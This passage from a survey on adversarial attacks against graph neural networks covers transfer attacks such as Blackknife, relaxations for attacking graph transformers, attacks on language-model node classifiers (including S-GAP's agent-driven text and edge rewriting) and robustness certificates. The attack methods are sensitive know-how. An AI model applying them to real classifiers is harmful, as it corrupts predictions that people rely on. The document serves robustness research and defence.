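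Attacks computed on a model that is hard to attack do not always transfer well to other models. Hou and colleagues also exchanged global attacks between pairs of models on Cora. Flips computed on RUNG worked well on other robust models, such as one that replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median, but poorly on undefended ones. RUNG ignores an edge when the vectors at its two ends are too far apart, so the attacker has to link nodes with similar vectors, and such links do little harm to a plain average. In Wu and colleagues' test, attacks computed on GAT transferred best, perhaps because GAT has no such cutoff. If so, the false neighbours that attract strong attention in GAT would have features that clearly point to another class, and those features would also affect a GCN. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

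### Blackknife: transfer without seeing the model or most of the graph

Transfer attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the whole graph. *Blackknife*, from June 2026, removes this assumption. It attacks models on graphs with several types of nodes and links, such as ACM, where the targets are papers and the model predicts their research areas. The attacker sees each target's links, its true class, and the raw features of the target, its neighbours and a limited pool of possible new neighbours. The attacker does not see the victim model's architecture or outputs until the flips are final.

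The attacker first merges the visible neighbourhoods of all the targets into one graph and trains a surrogate on it, a GCN with a separate weight matrix for each type of link. Merging helps because it connects target papers through shared authors, which gives the surrogate some two-step paths. Direct neighbourhoods are also quite informative on their own. A separate model that used only these classified 92% of test nodes correctly on ACM, 79% on DBLP (where the targets are authors) and 56% on IMDB (where they are films).

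The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the target's classification margin in the surrogate, with fractional flips as before. The projection pairs each deletion with an addition of the same link type, so the target's link counts stay the same. When the search ends, the attacker keeps the deletions with the largest flip values and matches each with an addition.

Two further terms make the changes harder to notice. One penalizes replacing a neighbour with one whose features are less similar to the target's. The other rewards altered neighbourhoods that a second network, trained in alternation with the attack, classifies as unaltered.

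The experiments targeted 10% of the papers, authors or films, one at a time. For each of five victim models, the table gives the share of correctly classified targets that became misclassified after at most three rewirings, or six flips.

| Graph | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RE-GNN | SeHGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 76.3% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| DBLP | 72.5% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 72.8% |
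| IMDB | 60.2% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 69.5% |

With a single rewiring, the success rates ranged from 23.5% to 57.8%. The five victim models differ considerably. For example, HAN applies attention along chosen sequences of link types, while HGT is built like a transformer. Still, the success rates on ACM are within about ten points of each other. With the same number of flips, the success rates of HGAttack, an older surrogate-based method that uses the full graph, ranged from 30.0% on RE-GNN to 95.2% on SeHGNN.

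The attack budget may partly explain why the results are similar across architectures, as with the universal attack. If a film has four links to actors and directors, three rewirings leave it with only one original neighbour, which would make it hard for most architectures to classify.

*Blackknife* reports the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with HGAttack, RL-S2V and GHAttack, a 2026 method that trains a network to generate the changes. On HGT with three rewirings, its optimized attack beat random rewiring by 52.5 points on ACM, 28.0 on DBLP and 24.2 on IMDB, which implies that random rewiring succeeded on about 32%, 41% and 39% of the targets. HGAttack did worse than random rewiring on DBLP (32.0%) and IMDB (23.8%), as did RL-S2V and GHAttack on ACM. The published methods were therefore weak baselines in this setting, and the lead over random rewiring is better evidence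 that a surrogate trained on direct neighbourhoods finds flips that transfer.

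## Attacks on graph transformers and language models that read graphs

GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but in any one layer a node still receives information only from nodes it is linked to. A graph transformer lets every node draw on every other node directly. Some newer classifiers pass a node's text, together with information about its neighbours, to a large language model. Both kinds of model use edges differently from a GCN, so flips computed on a GCN may miss their weak points.

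### How edges enter a graph transformer

In each layer of a graph transformer, node $i$ averages over all nodes $j$ with the weights

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(W_q h_i)^{\top}(W_k h_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the current vector of node $i$, $d$ is its length, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are trained matrices. The sum runs over every node in the graph and doesn't use the adjacency matrix, so with this formula alone an edge flip would have no effect. Designers add edge information separately, usually through positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the adjacency matrix and combined with the node features.

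Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built attacks for five such models:

| Model | How the edges enter |
|---|---|
| Graphormer | a trained vector for each node degree, and a trained number for each shortest-path distance, added to $w_{ij}$ |
| GRIT | probabilities that a short random walk leads from one node to another |
| SAN | eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs |
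| GPS | eigenvectors of the Laplacian, and a message-passing layer next to the attention |
| Polynormer | no encodings, but GAT-style layers before the global attention |

The Laplacian is the matrix $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues tend to have similar entries for nodes in the same densely linked part of the graph, so they work as rough coordinates.

In a graph transformer, one new edge can affect nodes beyond the two-hop limit of a GCN, because it can shorten the paths between many pairs of nodes and shift every entry of an eigenvector. Attention between all pairs of nodes also requires a lot of computation, which restricts most of these models to small graphs. Foth and colleagues therefore ran no tests on the citation networks.

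### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

Projected gradient descent needs a model that accepts fractional edges, as a GCN does. Graphormer has a separate vector for each whole-number degree, so it has none for a degree of 2.3. Its path lengths also count whole hops, so an edge of weight 0.01 counts either in full or not at all. As the weight changes, the distance jumps at one point and has a gradient of zero everywhere else, so the attacker can't use that gradient to choose which edges to flip.

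The remedy is a relaxed version of the model that the attacker uses only during the search. Foth and colleagues set three requirements for it. On any ordinary graph, it must give the same output as the original model. Between ordinary graphs, its output must be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere (a few kinks are acceptable, as with the ReLU). It must not take much more time or memory than the original.

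GRIT needs almost no modification to handle fractional edges, because its random-walk probabilities come from powers of $D^{-1}A$, which remain well defined when entries of $A$ are fractional.

#### Degrees and path lengths in Graphormer

For a fractional degree, Foth and colleagues mix the vectors of the two nearest whole degrees. If a node has two links and the attack gives a third a value of 0.3, its degree is 2.3 and it receives

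$$\tilde z_{2.3}=0.7\,z_2+0.3\,z_3 .$$

At a value of 1 this equals $z_3$, which satisfies the first requirement. The slope along the way is $z_3-z_2$.

To compute path lengths, Foth and colleagues treat an edge's value $p$ as the probability that the edge exists and give the edge a length of $1/p$. An edge with $p = 1$ has length 1, and a missing edge has infinite length. Suppose two nodes are five hops apart and the attack gives a direct link between them a value of 0.4. The link has length 2.5, so the distance between the nodes falls from 5 to 2.5, and Graphormer adds the average of its learned biases for distances 2 and 3 to the attention score.

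At a value of 0.1, the same link has length 10, so the old path is still shorter and the distance stays at 5. This is intentional, since an edge that will probably not exist should hardly affect the distances. But a new edge between connected nodes therefore gets no gradient through the path lengths while its value is small. Because the search starts with values close to zero, the first gradient for such an edge has to come from the degree vectors.

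#### Eigenvectors that jump

Eigenvectors are harder to relax. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and if two eigenvalues are equal, the choice of eigenvectors for them is arbitrary too. Foth and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the $2\times2$ identity matrix. Both its eigenvalues are 1, and a computer may return the eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. After even a tiny change to one diagonal entry, the only unit eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, up to sign.

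Instead of differentiating through the eigenvector calculation, Foth and colleagues estimate how a small change $\delta L$ in the Laplacian moves the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$:

$$\delta\lambda_i\approx u_i^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i,\qquad \delta u_i\approx\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j\ne\lambda_i}\frac{u_j^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\;u_j .$$

Each eigenvector changes by a small combination of the others, with more from those that have similar eigenvalues. For repeated eigenvalues, the attack first picks the eigenvectors of the original graph that change continuously into those of the altered graph. In the example, these are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are also eigenvectors of the identity matrix.

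The estimate is accurate only if the change is small compared with the gap between eigenvalues. For a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 1.1 and a change that couples their eigenvectors by 0.01, the formula adds −0.1 times the second eigenvector to the first, and the exact coefficient is −0.099. With the same change and eigenvalues of 1 and 1.01, the formula gives −1 and the exact coefficient is −0.62.

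#### Attention with fractional neighbours

SAN and Polynormer also contain attention that runs only over linked nodes. As with GAT, the attacker needs a rule for part of a neighbour. Foth and colleagues add $\log p_{ij}$ to the score $w_{ij}$, which turns the weight into

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

A neighbour with $p=0$ gets no weight, and one with $p=1$ gets its usual weight. If a target and its two neighbours all have the same score, adding an edge with $p=0.5$ to a fourth node with that score gives the new node a weight of $0.5/3.5$, or 0.14, compared with 0.25 if $p=1$. For SAN's attention over unlinked nodes, the rule uses $1-p_{ij}$.

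### Edge flips on CLUSTER

CLUSTER is a set of 12,000 artificial graphs with 117 nodes on average. Each graph has six clusters, and the input reveals the cluster of one node per cluster. The model has to infer the clusters of the other nodes from the links. Foth and colleagues trained the five transformers, a GCN, a GAT and a GATv2 (a variant of GAT), then attacked 50 test graphs with the weights fixed. Their adaptive attack runs PR-BCD with the tanh margin on the relaxed model.

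The table gives accuracy at a budget of 1% of edges, or about 20 flips per graph. For each model, it shows the combination of relaxations that worked best. In the last column, the attacker is not allowed to change the edges of the six revealed nodes.

| Model | No attack | Random flips | Adaptive attack | Adaptive, revealed nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
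| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

For GRIT, 20 flips cause about 40 more misclassifications. The task explains much of this. The model learns each cluster's label from the one node in it whose label is revealed, so an attacker who rewires that node can make the model mislabel the whole cluster. Random flips alone lower accuracy by about ten points, and Foth and colleagues found that most flips in the adaptive attacks involved the revealed nodes. Protecting those nodes removes 40% to 60% of the damage.

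The same weakness lets flips transfer easily between models, because every model depends on the same six nodes. Attacks computed on a GCN were strong against all the transformers, though the adaptive attack was stronger except at the smallest budgets.

At small budgets, all five transformers remained more accurate than the GCN, GAT and GATv2. They were also more accurate before the attack, so robustness does not explain all of that lead.

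Foth and colleagues also attacked single nodes in CLUSTER and compared the results with Nettack. Both attacks could change only edges with at least one end among the target's direct neighbours. With 4 or 10 flips, the adaptive attack was far stronger. With 18 or more, it stayed ahead against GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer. Nettack's linear surrogate can therefore be good enough for attacking a transformer when the budget is large, at least on a task where flips transfer this easily.

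Not all of the relaxations strengthened the attack. On SAN, using gradients through the attention alone left 53.9% accuracy, and adding the eigenvector estimate left 54.0%. On GRIT, including the gradient through the random-walk encodings helped, lowering accuracy after the attack from 49.5% to 44.1%. Foth and colleagues suggest trying the relaxations one at a time, since using all of them is not reliably best.

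### Whole graphs and added nodes

Transformers looked most fragile in the other experiments, which classify whole graphs and so provide little evidence about node classification. On Reddit Threads, the model predicts whether a thread is a discussion, using only who replied to whom. The adaptive attacks clearly beat random search and transfer from a GCN on every transformer tested except SAN, where the transferred flips did more damage. Foth and colleagues suspect that the eigenvector estimate adds noise to SAN's gradients.

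In two further datasets, the model has to detect fake news from trees of retweets. The attack is an injection attack, because the attacker adds real users from other trees. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. With a budget of 10%, Graphormer's accuracy fell from 98% to 38% on celebrity news, while SAN's stayed at about 90%. GRIT's fell from 98% to 35% on political news but only from 84% to about 74% on celebrity news. The GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. Neither family is more robust in general, and the ranking of the transformers also depends on the dataset.

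The two families differed more after adversarial training. Foth and colleagues trained Graphormer and a GCN on graphs that the attack kept altering during training. The GCN gained little, but Graphormer, previously one of the weakest models, became much more robust than the GCN. This is probably because attention can learn to give suspicious nodes little weight, while node degrees fix a GCN's averaging weights. They tested this only against users added to the fake-news trees, so it is unclear whether it helps a node classifier against edge flips. The training is also slow, because each altered graph needs new positional encodings.

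### Language models as node classifiers

In citation networks and online shops, nodes come with text that a language model can use directly. The effect of an edge flip then depends on how information about the neighbours is fed to the model. LLaGA, for instance, converts the target node's neighbourhood into a fixed-length sequence in which each position stands for a particular place around the target. A small trained network, the projector, translates the sequence into inputs for a frozen language model. GraphPrompter runs a graph neural network on the neighbourhood and gives the language model the result along with the target's text.

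In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with edge flips computed on a GCN. The table shows accuracy before and after Nettack, which altered the graph separately for each target node.

| Graph | LLaGA, before | LLaGA, after | GraphPrompter, before | GraphPrompter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8% | 50.0% | 67.7% | 60.5% |
| PubMed | 89.0% | 56.6% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
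| Products (subset) | 73.1% | 30.2% | 80.0% | 77.8% |

Edge flips barely affect GraphPrompter on two of the three graphs. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also found GraphPrompter more robust than LLaGA in most of their tests, and they attribute the difference to the models' designs. An edge flip changes LLaGA's whole sequence, while GraphPrompter can still use the target node's unaltered text.

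LLaGA's fixed-length sequence also creates a weakness. If the sequence has room for, say, ten neighbours and a paper has only four, placeholders fill the other six positions, and an attacker can replace them with distant nodes. This lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 89% to 42%, and to 36% when the false neighbour had many links. In a GCN, those links would reduce the false neighbour's influence because the model divides by degree. LLaGA doesn't, and the false neighbour's own neighbours can also fill the positions reserved for neighbours of neighbours.

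Retraining on the attacked graph helps LLaGA far more than it helps a GCN. Olatunji and colleagues changed 10% of Cora's edges with Mettack. LLaGA's accuracy fell from 89% to 44% with fixed weights, but only to 79% when they retrained the projector on the altered graph. Ngo and colleagues had found slightly more damage to a GCN after retraining than before. An evaluation that retrains LLaGA could therefore greatly overstate its robustness to attacks made after training.

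### Are they more robust than ordinary graph networks?

Unlike these two studies, *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain GCN next to the language models, on ten graphs and in an inductive setup. The researchers computed flips on a GCN with word-count features, using projected gradient descent on small graphs and GR-BCD on large ones, and transferred them to all the victim models. The budget was 20% of edges, or about two flips per test paper on Cora. The ordinary graph networks used text features from RoBERTa, an older language model, and the large language models were versions of Mistral-7B.

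The most robust of the large models was SFT-neighbor, Lei and colleagues' name for a language model fine-tuned on the text of each node and its neighbours, without graph embeddings. It ranked above most of the graph networks designed to resist attacks. GraphGPT, which also learns from written instructions, did about as well. LLaGA was about as vulnerable as a GCN, although it was more accurate than GraphGPT before the attack.

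Lei and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models rely on neighbours more cautiously. Their other tests support this. When they replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes and left the edges alone, the order reversed, with SFT-neighbor and GraphGPT losing a lot of accuracy while GCN and GAT held up well. The fine-tuned models' advantage under edge flips also depends on the graph. On PubMed, the text is almost enough to classify a node, so neighbours add little and flips do little harm. On two graphs of Amazon products, where neighbours add a lot, even the more robust models lost accuracy.

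This advantage may be overstated because all the flips came from a GCN. GAT looked more robust than it was under the same kind of test, and a language model differs from a GCN much more than GAT does. The text-replacement result makes it likely that SFT-neighbor depends less on edges, but an attack that measured the model's responses to individual flips would probably find more damaging flips.

### S-GAP: two edges and a rewritten text

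If language models rely on text, an attacker can change both the text and the edges. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack in *S-GAP*. The attacker has the original graph, its texts and the training labels, but knows nothing about the victim model and cannot query it. In the edge-modification setting, the attacker may add or delete at most two edges at the target node and rewrite that node's text, as long as the new text stays similar to the original.

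Three language-model agents carry out the search:

1. A planner writes down which part of the target's topic to keep and which foreign topic to bring in.
2. An attack agent chooses the edges. Nodes to link to come from a pool of those whose text is least similar to the target's, and edges to delete come from its current neighbours. The agent then rewrites the target's text to match the plan and produces several versions.
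3. A surrogate graph neural network scores each version by how far its confidence in the original class drops.
4. A main agent reviews the scores, and either sends written advice back to the planner or stops.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BadGraph, the closest earlier attack. BadGraph prompts a language model to delete the target's link to its most closely related neighbour, add a link to the least related of a few candidates, and work a keyword from the new neighbour into the target's text. It does this once, with no scoring or revision.

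S-GAP beat BadGraph and every other attack in all 12 edge-modification tests, leading the next-best attack by an average of 12.8 points. The tests covered four graphs and three victim models, LLaGA, RGLM and TEA-GLM, which all turn graph information into inputs for a language model. On ogbn-arxiv, S-GAP changed 23% to 30% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 16% to 22% for BadGraph and 3% to 11% for Nettack.

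Li, Zheng and colleagues also ran S-GAP on Cora and PubMed with only its edge flips and with only its text changes. The table gives the share of correct predictions that each attack overturned.

| Graph | Victim | Nettack | PR-BCD | S-GAP, edges only | S-GAP, text only | S-GAP, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LLaGA | 38.3% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Cora | RGLM | 28.4% | 22.5% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 49.2% |
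| Cora | TEA-GLM | 10.2% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.7% |
| PubMed | LLaGA | 27.3% | 13.3% | 13.6% | 16.5% | 49.0% |
| PubMed | RGLM | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 21.4% | 47.8% |
| PubMed | TEA-GLM | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 38.6% | 56.9% |

When limited to flipping edges, S-GAP is weaker than Nettack in every row, overturning 11.7% of predictions on average against Nettack's 18.9%. S-GAP's lead over the older attacks therefore comes from rewriting text and from combining the rewritten text with the edge flips. Nettack probably does better on edges because it tests every possible neighbour on its surrogate model, while S-GAP considers only a pool of nodes chosen for their dissimilar text.

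Changing edges alone overturns 11.7% of predictions and changing text alone overturns 25.1%, but changing both overturns 49.8%, which is more than the sum of the two. Perhaps a false neighbour influences the model more when the target's text mentions the neighbour's topic. The full attack may also benefit from having more kinds of change to score and revise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

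Li, Zheng and colleagues also had a language model rate how plausible the edges looked. On Cora it rated 45% of S-GAP's edges highly, compared with 5% of Nettack's and 67% of the original citations. But it judged each edge by the texts at both ends, and S-GAP had rewritten one of those texts, so the choice of edges probably explains only part of S-GAP's result.

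## Which edges the attacks flip and how few are enough

Nettack's false citations look implausible because they link papers that have little in common. Other attacks also tend to link such papers. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the integrated-gradients attack in 2019, compared the words of linked papers in Cora-ML before and after several attacks. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both abstracts divided by the number in at least one. Two abstracts of 50 distinct words that share ten have a similarity of 10/90, or 0.11.

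In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three links. It deleted the link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Wu and colleagues tested how much such links matter by deleting every edge between papers without a common word and retraining the GCN. On the unattacked graph, accuracy hardly changed, from 80.9% to 80.7%. On graphs altered by four different attacks, the share of 40 targets that the GCN classified correctly rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 77.5%. Most of the damage therefore came from links between papers with no shared words. The test is weaker evidence that this filter would stop attacks, because an attacker who knew about it could choose neighbours that share one word with the target.

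### Counting the flips

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, counted the kinds of flips. They used Nettack to flip one edge for each of 180 targets per graph and examined the effective flips on targets that a GCN had classified correctly. A flip reduces homophily if it adds a link between two classes or deletes a link within one. The last column gives the share of random links that would join different classes if all classes were the same size.

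| Graph | Edges within a class | Flips that add an edge | Flips that reduce homophily, by true class | The same, by predicted class | Random links between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| PubMed | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Citeseer | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| FB100 | 53% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Snap | 13% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 80% |

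The second column of percentages is weak evidence that additions are more effective than deletions. Almost all possible flips are additions, so an attacker who flipped edges at random would also add an edge almost every time. Damage is better evidence. In the worked example for Nettack, an addition did about ten times as much damage as a deletion.

The tendency to flip edges between nodes of different classes is clearer. On PubMed, about a third of random links would be between nodes of the same class, but none of Nettack's 153 flips were.

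### Why poorly connected neighbours do the most damage

A small calculation shows how many false neighbours a GCN needs before it changes its prediction. Suppose the target has $d$ neighbours with four links each, and the words of the target and its neighbours all favour the true class equally ($r=-1$). The attacker adds $k$ neighbours whose words favour another class just as strongly ($r=+1$), and each of these had $g$ links before the attack. After one averaging step with GCN weights, the model misclassifies the target if

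$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{g+2}}>\frac{d}{\sqrt5}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d+k+1}}.$$

The left side is the evidence from the false neighbours, and the right side is the evidence from the real neighbours plus the target's own words. All three terms contain the factor $1/\sqrt{d+k+1}$, which cancels. The table gives the smallest $k$ that works.

| Earlier links of each false neighbour | Target with 2 links | Target with 10 links | Target with 50 links |
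|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 32 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 68 |
| 98 | 12 | 47 | 225 |

The number of flips needed grows almost in proportion to the target's degree, because the false neighbours have to outweigh the real ones. It also grows with the square root of the false neighbours' degree, so an isolated node counts about seven times as much as one with 98 links. Real neighbours also count less the more links they have. If the neighbours of the target with ten links had 99 links each instead of four, two isolated false neighbours would be enough instead of seven.

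These numbers are based on the assumption that false neighbours affect the prediction no more than real ones do. Attackers can usually do better by choosing nodes whose words strongly indicate another class.

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, reach the same conclusion from the gradients. In a GCN, the gradient for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, which is largest when both nodes have few links. Their derivation leaves out the nodes' words, so it explains which of two equally misleading neighbours an attack will choose, but not which nodes are misleading. They also trained a classifier to recognize attacked nodes from network statistics such as degree. With only the most informative statistic, its accuracy was above 75% for Nettack and as high as 98% for GradArgmax.

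On FB100, a Facebook network with a mean degree of 77, almost all the false neighbours that Nettack chose had only one or two links, and none had more than five.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of eight architectures seems to contradict this, because the edges altered by Nettack had a higher mean degree than the others, 4.9 compared with 3.4. But random flips produced a similar gap, 4.5 compared with 3.3. An added edge raises the degree of both its ends, which probably explains most of the difference. If the 4.9 averages the two ends of each edge, and four additions took a typical target from 3.4 edges to 7.4, the false neighbours had only about 1.4 edges before the attack.

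Their results for edge betweenness, the share of shortest paths in the graph that run through an edge, are more informative. Betweenness was about five times as high for the edges that Nettack altered as for the others, but only about twice as high for random flips. High betweenness would be expected if attacks link different classes, because a link between two distant topics becomes a shortcut between them.

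### Flips that share a node

An attacker with several flips can also choose how to combine them. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* calculates how far a node's vector moves on average, given how the features of different nodes are correlated. In the simplest case, the model adds up the features of a node's neighbours. If an attacker flips the edges from $u$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $w$, the expected squared change at $u$ for one feature is

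$$K_{vv}+K_{ww}+2\,\sigma_v\sigma_w K_{vw}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is $+1$ for an addition and $-1$ for a deletion, and $K_{vw}$ is the average product of the feature's values at $v$ and $w$. If $K_{vv}$ and $K_{ww}$ are 1 and $K_{vw}$ is 0.5, adding both $v$ and $w$ as neighbours of $u$ gives an expected squared change of 3. Adding them to two different nodes gives 1 at each, or 2 in total. Two additions from the same other class therefore reinforce each other. A deletion within the target's class and an addition from another class also reinforce each other if the features of the two classes are negatively correlated. The random baseline DICE combines this kind of deletion with this kind of addition.

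The formula measures how far a vector moves but not whether it moves towards another class. An attack that maximizes the expected change lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 80.1% to 77.9% with 1,000 flips and fixed weights, while random flips lowered it to 78.3%. Projected gradient descent, which also uses the direction, added almost ten percentage points of error with about 270 flips in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The expected-change attack was much stronger against a simplified version of GIN, which sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, and lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 56.7%.

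### Where the pattern fails

In FB100 and Snap (a sample of a patent citation network), linked nodes often belong to different classes. Half of the links Nettack added to FB100 joined nodes of the same true class, as random linking would, but the GCN predicted different classes for the two nodes in every link. Nettack can use a node of the target's own class as a false neighbour if the model misclassifies that node, because the node affects the model's prediction only through its features and links.

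Zhu, Jin and colleagues also prove when linking different classes should stop working. They assume a two-layer linear model that averages neighbours equally, and a graph in which every node has the same share of neighbours from its own class. If this share is higher than chance, a flip at the target can raise the attacker's loss only by reducing homophily. If it is far below chance, the rule can reverse. For a target with $d$ links and $C$ classes, where $d>C-2$, the other end of the edge must have at least

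$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

links. With five classes and a target with ten links, this means at least seven. If the other node has 20 links, and fewer than 8.4% of all links are within a class, the attacker does damage by linking the target to its own class. This is because a well-connected node of that class has neighbours mainly from other classes, and their features reach the target in the second averaging step.

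The Nettack attacks on the two graphs did not test this reversal, because every false neighbour Nettack chose had five links or fewer. Results may differ more on other graphs. With a single flip on Squirrel and Chameleon, a gradient attack succeeded about 20 to 30 times as often as Nettack.

The preference for poorly connected nodes also depends on the model. GAT and PPRGo do not reduce a false neighbour's weight according to its degree, and false neighbours with many links worked better against LLaGA.

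### Bounds from attacks and certificates

If an attack changes a node's prediction with $k$ flips, the minimum number of flips for that node is at most $k$. In Geisler and colleagues' test, one flip was enough for at least 22.9% of the nodes in Cora-ML.

A failed attack proves nothing. Only a certificate can show that $k$ flips are too few, which gives a lower bound of $k+1$.

Suppose a paper has a margin of 5. The best known attack lowers the margin by 3 with the first flip, 1.5 with the second and 1 with the third. Suppose there is also a proof that no flip can lower it by more than 3, regardless of earlier flips.

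| Flips | Lowest margin the proof allows | Margin after the best known attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | no attack can succeed |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 3 | −4 | −0.5 | three flips are enough |

The smallest number of flips that works is either two or three. The worst margin after two flips is between −1 and 0.5, and neither this proof nor a longer list of failed attacks can determine its sign. For a direct attack in Cora-ML, testing all 3.9 million pairs of edge flips at the target would settle the question. If the attacker can flip edges anywhere in the graph, there are far too many pairs to test, but a tighter proof or a better attack might settle it.

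### A certificate based on PageRank

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) presented the first robustness certificate for changes to a graph's edges. The certificate applies to models that average scores using personalized PageRank, including a close relative of APPNP, but not to a GCN with ReLU. Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for the GCN in 2020.

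Let $r_u$ measure how far node $u$'s own score favours a competing class over the predicted one. The target's margin is then

$$m_t=-\sum_u\Pi_{tu}\,r_u ,$$

where $\Pi_{tu}$ is the share of time that a random walker who keeps returning to the target spends at $u$. Edge flips change the walker's route but not the values $r_u$. The attacker's problem is to send the walker to nodes with high values of $r$.

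Bojchevski and Günnemann first consider local budgets, where each node $i$ has its own limit $b_i$ on the number of outgoing links that can change. To find the worst possible graph, they use policy iteration, a standard method for planning a sequence of decisions:

1. Start with any set of flips.
2. For each node $i$, compute $x_i$, the total reward that the walker can expect from there before jumping back. It equals $r_i+(1-\alpha)\,\bar x_i$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of jumping back at each step and $\bar x_i$ is the average of $x$ over the nodes that $i$ links to.
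3. Score each possible flip. Adding a link from $i$ to $j$ scores $x_j-\bar x_i$, and deleting one scores $\bar x_i-x_j$.
4. At each node, choose up to $b_i$ flips with the highest positive scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the flips no longer change.

For example, suppose a node links to three others with $x$ values of −2, −1 and 0, which average −1. Linking it to a node with $x=3$ scores 4. Deleting its link to the node with $x=-2$ scores 1. With a budget of one, the attacker adds the new link, which raises the average to 0. With a budget of two, the attacker also deletes the link to the node with $x=-2$, which raises the average to 0.67.

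This search finds the exact optimum because each node has its own budget of flips. Increasing the reward from one node can only increase the reward from nodes where a walk might reach it. The best flips are therefore the same for every target, and one run for each pair of classes covers the whole graph. If the worst margin is positive, no attack within the local budgets can succeed, and if it is negative, the algorithm has found a successful attack.

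#### The tested budgets

In experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer, the attacker could change up to $\max(d-11+s,\,0)$ links at a node with $d$ links, where $s$ sets the strength of the attack. At $s=10$, the attacker could change all but one of each node's number of links, which allowed more than 5,000 flips at once on Cora-ML. At $s=6$, the attacker could change none at nodes with five or fewer links. The share of nodes certified in these experiments is therefore hard to compare with results for an attacker who has three flips to use anywhere.

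In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, the certified share fell as $s$ rose and was significantly higher when the attacker could only delete edges, which supports the view that additions do more damage. Nodes whose two-hop neighbourhoods contained mostly their own class were the most robust. Training the model to increase its worst-case margins raised the certified share by around 13% at $s=10$. Making the walker jump back more often also helped, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%.

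#### One budget for the whole graph

When all nodes share a limit on the total number of flips, a flip at one node leaves fewer for the others, and finding the exact optimum is computationally hard. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead solve an easier problem in which the attacker can make more flips than the real one. In effect, each flip at a node counts toward the limit as the walker's visits to that node divided by an upper bound on those visits, rather than as 1. If the walker visits a node half as often as the bound allows, a flip there counts as half a flip.

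If the prediction survives this stronger attacker, it also survives the real one. Otherwise, the result is usually undecided, as with two flips in the example above. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested this version only on deletions. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) later extended the PageRank certificate to attacks where added and deleted edges count differently toward the attacker's limit.

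Certificates for single nodes also understate a model's robustness to global attacks. Each certificate assumes the worst graph for its own node, but a global attacker has to choose one altered graph for all nodes. The share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore only a lower bound on the accuracy after a global attack. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) combines the certificates for individual nodes to account for the shared graph.

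### Randomized smoothing with few added edges

Randomized smoothing, which EvA also attacks, takes a majority vote over altered copies of a graph. It works for any model because it needs only the model's predictions. In 2020, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann adapted it to sparse graphs by using different probabilities for deleting and adding edges. Flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability would leave the real edges outnumbered by false ones. In Cora-ML, a probability of just 1% would add about 39,000 false edges to the 7,981 real ones.

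An example shows how the proof works. Suppose each copy omits each existing edge with a probability of 0.6 and includes each missing edge with a probability of 0.001. If an attacker adds one edge, the share of copies containing it rises from 0.1% to 40%, and the share without it falls from 99.9% to 60%. The probabilities for all other pairs of nodes stay the same.

In the worst case for the defender, every vote for the true class comes from copies without the edge. A class with a share $p$ of the votes then keeps $0.6\,p/0.999$. If $p$ is above 83.3%, this is more than half, so no single added edge can change the majority. The same reasoning gives the other entries in the table.

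| Flips | Votes needed to certify additions | Votes needed to certify deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 70.0% |
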